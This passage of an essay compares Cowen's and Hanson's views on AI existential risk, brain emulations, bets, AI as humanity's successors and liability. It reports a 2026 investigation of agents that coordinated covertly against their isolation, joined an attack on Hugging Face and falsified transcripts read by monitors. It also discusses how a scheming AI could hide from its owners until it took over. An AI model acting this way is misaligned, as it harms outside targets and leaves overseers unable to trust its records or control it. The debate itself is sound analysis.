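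Cowen should be wary of this evidence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he stated what he calls Cowen's Third Law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". The problem he had with the neuroscientists also applies to investors. If few of them have thought about a question, the price mostly reflects their inattention.

### Models, markets and bets on AI

In "Unauthorized Topics", Hanson also predicted what Cowen would say about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He seems to have expected Cowen to be more respectful because famous people had endorsed the topic. One reader objected that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had reputations as geniuses but no expertise in AI. Hanson confirmed in the comments on Overcoming Bias that, as far as he knew, Cowen had not yet commented on superintelligence.

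If that was the prediction, it failed. In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), Cowen spoke of the worry that AI "may pulp us into paperclips" and wondered how it had become intertwined with a movement that also fights malaria. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other specialists disagreed, but the worry had far more expert support than ems ever did, and Cowen did not defer to that support.

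He asked for published models instead. On the podcast EconTalk that month, he said that anyone worried about climate change or Covid could point to models that others could check against data, but that he could find none for AI ending the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already written something close to this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument into six steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. Carlsmith later raised the figure to more than 10 percent. The economist Charles Jones published a formal model, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024, but it takes the risk of extinction as given and works out how much of it people should accept in exchange for growth.

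Neither fully satisfies Cowen's request, since Carlsmith's probabilities are personal judgments that nobody can check against past cases. But Cowen had accused Hanson of false precision in 2007, and he distrusts the standard growth models when economists apply them to AI, so it is odd that he counts the lack of a formal model so heavily against the worriers. A model can still be useful when nobody believes its numbers, because it shows which step people disagree about.

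People worried about AI risk usually answer Cowen's demand for a winning investment by saying that they couldn't collect the profits if they were dead. They could borrow and spend now, but few lenders would let them borrow enough to affect interest rates. AI chipmakers' shares have risen many times over since 2022, so AI easily passes the test that ems failed in 2016, but those prices reflect expected profits and provide very little information about a small chance of catastrophe.

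Hanson prefers to ask people to bet. Kling quotes him saying that the words "Do you want to bet" immediately make people wonder how they could be wrong. He also advises people to have fewer opinions and leave most topics to those who know them better. A bet on extinction needs special terms, because someone who bet on it and won could not collect. In 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This was in effect a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone short of cash might accept it without expecting the world to end, so even a real bet can be weak evidence of what the bettors believe. Bets on milder events that should come before extinction, such as an AI copying itself out of a laboratory, would be more informative.

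### Language models came first

Some of Hanson's readers foresaw that brain emulations would face competition from neural networks. In 2016 one of them argued on Overcoming Bias that training neural networks would be cheaper than scanning brains, because scanning needed a new technology and companies were already making money from neural networks. Hanson had written that we have far more reason to doubt that anyone will learn to "hand-code" software as broadly smart as humans. Another reader replied that programmers no longer did that. Google DeepMind's program for about 50 Atari games received only the pixels on the screen and learned the rest. Hanson was not persuaded, because AI had gone through bursts of excitement every decade or two and experts had long put human-level AI about 30 or 40 years away.

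By 2019 Hanson had become more confident in ems. In "Why Age of Em Will Happen", which Panickssery's *Our Future* reprints, he raised his estimate that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide from at least 5 percent to 80 percent. He argued that old technologies can survive alongside new ones, as walking has survived alongside cars because journeys differ so much. Mental work is even more varied, so he expected human minds to remain the best tool for many jobs. Those minds now run on biological hardware that hardly improves, while computers get better every year. Ems would remove that handicap and might regain jobs that humans had already lost to software.

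Hanson offered to bet on this at even odds. He would win if ems earned more than an agreed share of world income, which one reader of Overcoming Bias proposed setting at 10 percent, within a set number of economic doublings. The count of doublings would start only when an em became as cheap as a typical human worker. If ems never arrived, the bet would never end, so a doubter like Cowen could never collect.

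Hanson's case also depended on a contrast between brains and software. He thought brains were extremely well integrated, while programmers build software from separate modules, which makes it quick to write but also quick to decay. He concluded that software would need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what they do best. As in his debate with Yudkowsky, he dismissed the idea of a sudden breakthrough by one team as "pretty crazy".

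Language models fit this picture badly, although, as Hanson expected, no single team had the insight and kept it. A language model is one large network that learns many skills together, not an assembly of modules written by hand. That is closer to his description of a brain than to his description of ordinary software, and companies have been willing to make the enormous investments. The hardware argument still holds, because an em would run on improving computers too. Hanson has since discussed ems and language models on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, where he also compared human brains to legacy software, the old programs that companies keep running because replacing them is hard.

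Brain emulation has advanced more slowly. Language models can write like people without emulating a brain, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares them to airplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. Researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly, which has about 140,000, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Scientists at the institute estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish could be less than a decade away. According to the Asimov Press essay, it is plausible that people reading it now will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

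AI is part of the reason for that optimism. Tracing neurons through images of brain tissue used to take a great deal of human labor. *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a Google tool called PATHFINDER can now check about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, a million copies of the tool would need about two years for a human brain. If AI makes ems possible in this way, they will enter an economy where AI already does much of the work Hanson expected them to do. He has said that his scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income at first. Their wages might well fall to subsistence, as he predicts, but much of the remaining world income would go to AI.

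## Arguments about control, extinction and AI as humanity's successor

Cowen and Hanson both reject the prediction that AI will kill everyone. Cowen thinks nobody can see far enough ahead to make such a prediction, while Hanson thinks we can see far enough to call extinction very unlikely. Hanson also regards future AIs as our descendants and would accept their running the world, whereas Cowen makes the smaller claim that AI will take over much intellectual work.

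### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023) approached existential risk through history in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay he had first posted on Marginal Revolution that March. He wrote that nearly all living Americans have known only a world in which the United States was dominant and technology did not change radically. He thought AI was ending that technological calm and that American dominance was also under strain.

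Cowen next argues that nobody can foresee where such a change will lead. People who saw the first printing presses had no idea that scientific and industrial revolutions would follow, or that presses would print the works of Lenin and Hitler. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that long arguments about AI tend toward pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a changed society would hold together.

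Despite his uncertainty, Cowen does not favor stopping AI development, because he thinks stopping is not a real option. He argues that the old stability is ending anyway, he saw no prospect of international cooperation, and he thinks waiting might mean a "more Chinese" version of the same problem. What matters, then, is whether AI brings benefits in return. He expects large ones, including help with other existential risks, and concludes that "we should take the plunge." He still favors work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has paid for some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

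Cowen also objected on political grounds that May, in the EconTalk interview where he asked for published models. According to the episode description in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thought people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and "empower the state" to lower a risk that is far from certain. A worldwide ban would indeed require governments to monitor large computers everywhere, but it would be less intrusive if it covered only the few data centers big enough to train the most advanced models.

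The blogger Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the idea that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. This seems right. Many different futures could also end in extinction. If 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures contain no people, the risk of extinction is 20 percent, even though each future has a probability of only 0.1 percent.

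Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed with Cowen that radical change had returned, but thought one result was fairly predictable. If humans build minds much more capable than their own and take no special care, they should expect to lose control of the future. We can predict that a chess master will beat a beginner even if we can't predict the moves.

Cowen can answer that people have feared many technologies and humanity is still here. That is some evidence, though mostly about technologies that do not make plans of their own. He is also not consistently agnostic about long-run effects, since he forecast that the good from AI would "considerably outweigh the bad".

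Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, took a position between Cowen and the pessimists in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He thought alignment was a solvable machine learning problem that very few people were trying to solve. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and perhaps 100,000 researchers making AI more capable. Cowen could accept all of that, since he supports alignment work. But if safety depends on work that hardly anyone is doing, the speed of AI development matters a lot, and Cowen's essay mostly treats the choice as whether to go ahead.

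### Hanson's list of unlikely conditions

Hanson was willing to argue about the details, and restated his position in *AI risk, again* (2023) after ChatGPT had alarmed many of his readers. He accepted that an AI might in principle destroy humanity, but thought the scenario was very unlike anything we have experienced. He noted that farming and industry each changed large parts of the world together, instead of one small part exterminating the rest. The spread of our own species is less reassuring, since a fairly small population in Africa expanded until every other kind of human was gone.

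He gave the fullest version the next month in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). For foom to kill everyone, an AI must find a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method allowed. The method must work across a very wide range of tasks, and the project must keep it from rivals long enough to pull ahead. The AI must also change from a tool into an agent that pursues goals, and its goals must change radically as it grows. Finally, the owners, who test and monitor a very profitable product, must fail to notice. Hanson put the chance of all this at much less than 1 percent.

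The estimate depends on how closely the conditions are connected. If there are six and each has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 0.07 percent. If the first has a 30 percent chance and each of the others becomes 80 percent likely once it is met, the chance of all six is about 10 percent. Some connection seems likely, because an AI that had learned to improve itself quickly would probably improve at many tasks and might be good at hiding things from its owners. Two of the conditions also look less rare than in 2023, because general-purpose models now get better at many kinds of work together and companies sell them as agents.

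Hanson has a second argument, which applies even if AIs become agents with their own goals. He doubts that kindness is what mainly stops people from killing and robbing each other. Working adults could seize retirees' property, for example, but they fear legal punishment and disapproval, and they fear that one successful seizure would make it easier for others to rob them next. He expects similar fears to restrain AIs. The comparison is imperfect, though, because workers expect to grow old and so have a personal reason to protect retirees, while AIs don't expect to become human.

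### Whether the owners would notice

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira attacked Hanson's use of history. He asked readers to imagine predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. They would calculate the answer from the energy of the explosion and ignore that the economy had never changed so quickly before. He wanted Hanson to reason about AI in the same way, from how it works. A commenter who was evidently Hanson objected that Shapira had no basis other than history for estimating how fast AI would improve. This is a fair answer to the analogy, since nobody has a theory of self-improving software comparable to the physics of bombs.

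A separate comment, also evidently by Hanson, objected to explaining why owners would miss the warning signs by assuming that their AI is already superintelligent. An AI becomes superintelligent only after a period of growth, during which it is still weak enough to catch. This is a good point, but it holds only if owners are watching for the right things during that period.

Other commenters doubted that they would be. One cited Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, which went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, another software flaw, which went unnoticed for about seven. Someone, again evidently Hanson, answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon find out if customers were unhappy. A critic replied that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to behave badly enough to hurt revenue beforehand. Companies have strong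 reasons to find failures that annoy customers, but such an AI would keep customers satisfied until it was too late.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had coordinated for days on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This weakens Hanson's premise, because a leading laboratory with every reason to watch its agents still failed to keep them apart. Some agents even falsified parts of their own transcripts, the records a monitor would read. But OpenAI did learn of the attack, and the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was scoring them. The episode shows that owners can miss dangerous behavior for a while, but not that they would miss an AI growing powerful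 enough to overcome everyone else.

### Waiting for concrete signs

In a September 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. Those people would have known nothing useful, and their successors would have had more knowledge and money. He expected AI to show concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act.

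His reasoning depends on what he calls lumpiness, or how much progress comes in big jumps. If human-level AI will arrive in one unpredictable jump, and the average wait is 200 years, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that it comes next year. Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify working on it now. But if AI needs thousands of small advances, it might take 200 years, give or take 10 percent, and the chance that it comes next year is practically zero. He thought most innovation came from small advances. Even in locomotives, the best models since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, with a few bigger steps.

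Hanson also worried that people who raised the alarm too early would teach the public to ignore it. At the time he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The comparison with the year 1000 no longer works, because researchers can now study the systems that worry them. Agents that break out of their assigned tasks are surely a concrete sign of a problem. By Hanson's own 2019 test, serious work on controlling AI is now worth paying for. He may still have been right to expect warning signs before a catastrophe.

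### AI as our descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (August 2023), Hanson argued that people who fear AIs misapply an old instinct by treating them as invading aliens, when they are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behavior and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, AIs learn from us to express and value friendship, law, music and liberty, and will pass such things on to the AIs they help build.

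Hanson compares fear of AI to opposing space settlement because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might attack them. He points out that those people don't exist yet and will be our own descendants. He thinks natural selection gives us no reason to favor our generation over theirs. He says we should expect AIs to have different values, as our grandchildren will, and he wants to leave them free to choose what they become.

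One can accept his definition of genes and still reject the conclusion. Natural selection explains why parents love their children, but not what anyone should value. And people who would happily let their grandchildren disagree with them about religion would object if the grandchildren wanted to kill them. Hanson is aware of this objection. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a blog post that seems to date from mid-2026, he expects AIs to win conflicts with us but also to inherit some respect for their ancestors. He grants that they might kill us but calls this "hardly something to expect". A reader who agreed that AIs are our descendants pointed out that we still don't let children drive cars until they are mature enough.

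Hanson told the host of Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity* that he did not place much importance on the future sharing all his values. In his view, new forms usually come to dominate old ones, as farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, and people in the old world should join the new one as best they can. He wants civilization to grow in capacity, wisdom and size, so long as its members find their lives about as meaningful as most humans have.

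That last condition is demanding. An em copies a human brain, so there is some reason to think its life would feel like something. Nobody knows whether this is true of a language model. In the April essay, Hanson declined to speculate about when AIs might become conscious, saying that it hardly affected his analysis. That is true of his forecasts, but consciousness matters a great deal to whether he should welcome AIs as successors, because a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would contain none of the meaningful lives he hopes for.

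### Caplan's 40 percent

Humans might do badly even if their successors are happy. Hanson expects humans to retire comfortably in the em economy, but in 2016 Bryan Caplan argued that this retirement would not last. Ems would run fast enough to experience thousands of years in one human year, and Caplan asked what would happen if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of taking humanity's property.

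If an em generation lasts 25 to 30 years, ems go through about 100 generations in 2,500 to 3,000 years of their experience. The chance that all 100 leave humans alone is 0.995 to the 100th power, or about 61 percent. The risk is about 39 percent in one human year, which Caplan rounds to 40, and about 63 percent over two.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. The ems might respect human property because they would depend on the same laws, banks and courts, and because many would have personal ties to living humans. Hanson called this "a reasonable hope" rather than an assurance that people need not worry. He added that the age of em might last only a year or two on the human calendar, and that he could say little about what came after. Caplan responded in Econlib (2016) that guarantees were irrelevant, since his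 own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and he asked Hanson to say what was wrong with it.

Caplan's figure is flawed because it assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, however well earlier generations behaved, but correcting this does not remove the problem. Suppose nine em societies out of ten would never take human property, while the tenth has a 5 percent chance of doing so in each generation. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5 percent. Over 100 generations it rises to only about 10 percent, because a society that has left humans alone for a long time is probably one of the safe ones. The long-run risk therefore depends on how stable em institutions would be, which Hanson does not settle in his reply.

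The exchange also makes Hanson's low estimate of doom less comforting. His figure of under 1 percent is for foom, and doesn't cover a slower loss of control in which many ems or AIs grow rich under ordinary law and later change the law. In the April essay he accepted that AIs might gradually come to hold most wealth, and that humans might no longer be central to running civilization even if they lived comfortably.

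### What Cowen thinks AI will replace

In March 2026 Cowen published a free online monograph of about 40,000 words, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism is the idea that choices and prices depend on the value of a little more or a little less of something. Water is essential to life, but one more glass is worth almost nothing to someone with a working tap. Economists have used this idea to reason through problems since the 1870s, often by intuition. The last chapter is called "Why Marginalism Will Dwindle, and What Will Replace It?", and Cowen's website describes the work as partly about machines that "see around corners that humans cannot".

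*Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, says that Cowen is waiting for the machines to take over. That phrase is the blogger's, and the post describes Cowen as lamenting that economic intuition no longer seems to work. The decline of a way of doing economics is very different from the end of humanity, and someone can believe that AI will be a better economist than any human without thinking that it should succeed us.

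Cowen's other statements also suggest that he expects humanity to survive. In a 2025 essay for The Free Press, *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human*, he and Avital Balwit of Anthropic predicted a crisis over what it means to be human once AI is smarter than we are, but also an age of human flourishing. At the Sana AI Summit in May 2026, he said that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs, according to Fortune (2026). He was more concerned about the psychological, social and institutional difficulty of adjusting. He also told an interviewer from The Point that he had never been convinced AI would destroy the world, according to *I've never been convinced that AI will rise up* on the Stanford blog Book Haven.

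Cowen accepts that AI will outdo humans at much of what he does for a living, but in these statements he does not endorse Hanson's view that AIs are heirs who may rightly displace us. In 2018, however, he doubted that people would still be around in 50,000 years. Hanson hopes our descendants will fill the galaxy, and he would accept machines as those descendants.

### Pauses, liability and insurance

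Both men oppose a pause in AI research and distrust the authority that would enforce one. In *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson argues that regions that blocked big changes in the past mostly suffered for it. Each new change is unprecedented in some way, so he wants concrete reasons to think AI is worse than the others. He says that committees with the power to hold back a change until it seemed safe have typically blocked it indefinitely, and he knows of no case in which one later let the change through. He adds that a committee able to enforce a global pause would need frightening powers, and that we would learn little while waiting, since most of what we know about AI comes from using it.

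In *AI risk, again*, he rejected the argument that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies slowing AI down, because that argument assumes we would get the same progress later. His favorite example is nuclear power, where he thinks seventy years of regulation prevented most of what the technology could have done. The example supports his fear that delay becomes permanent. It is less helpful for deciding how much delay to accept, since no reactor accident could have killed everyone.

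Hanson would extend liability law to cases in which an AI's failure could hurt outsiders more than its owner, and might require companies to carry enough insurance to pay. For workers, he proposes "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. Workers would be paid in shares of a worldwide portfolio of the things AI needs, such as computers, energy, patents and land. Those assets should be worth far more if that happened, so the insurer could afford to pay everyone at once. Hanson prefers this to a basic income that each country funds by taxing its own AI industry, because the industry may be concentrated in a few places.

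Cowen's 2023 case relied more on international rivalry. He thought AI could extend American leadership a little longer and that a country unwilling to face more intelligence might be in decline anyway. Hanson's proposals are more specific and require less of the state than a pause would. Their main weakness is that no court can collect damages after an extinction, so ordinary liability gives companies too little reason to avoid one. Hanson tries to address this by proposing to charge companies extra for incidents that come close to foom. This would give them a reason to prevent small breakouts, such as the attack on Hugging Face, after which courts could still collect damages.
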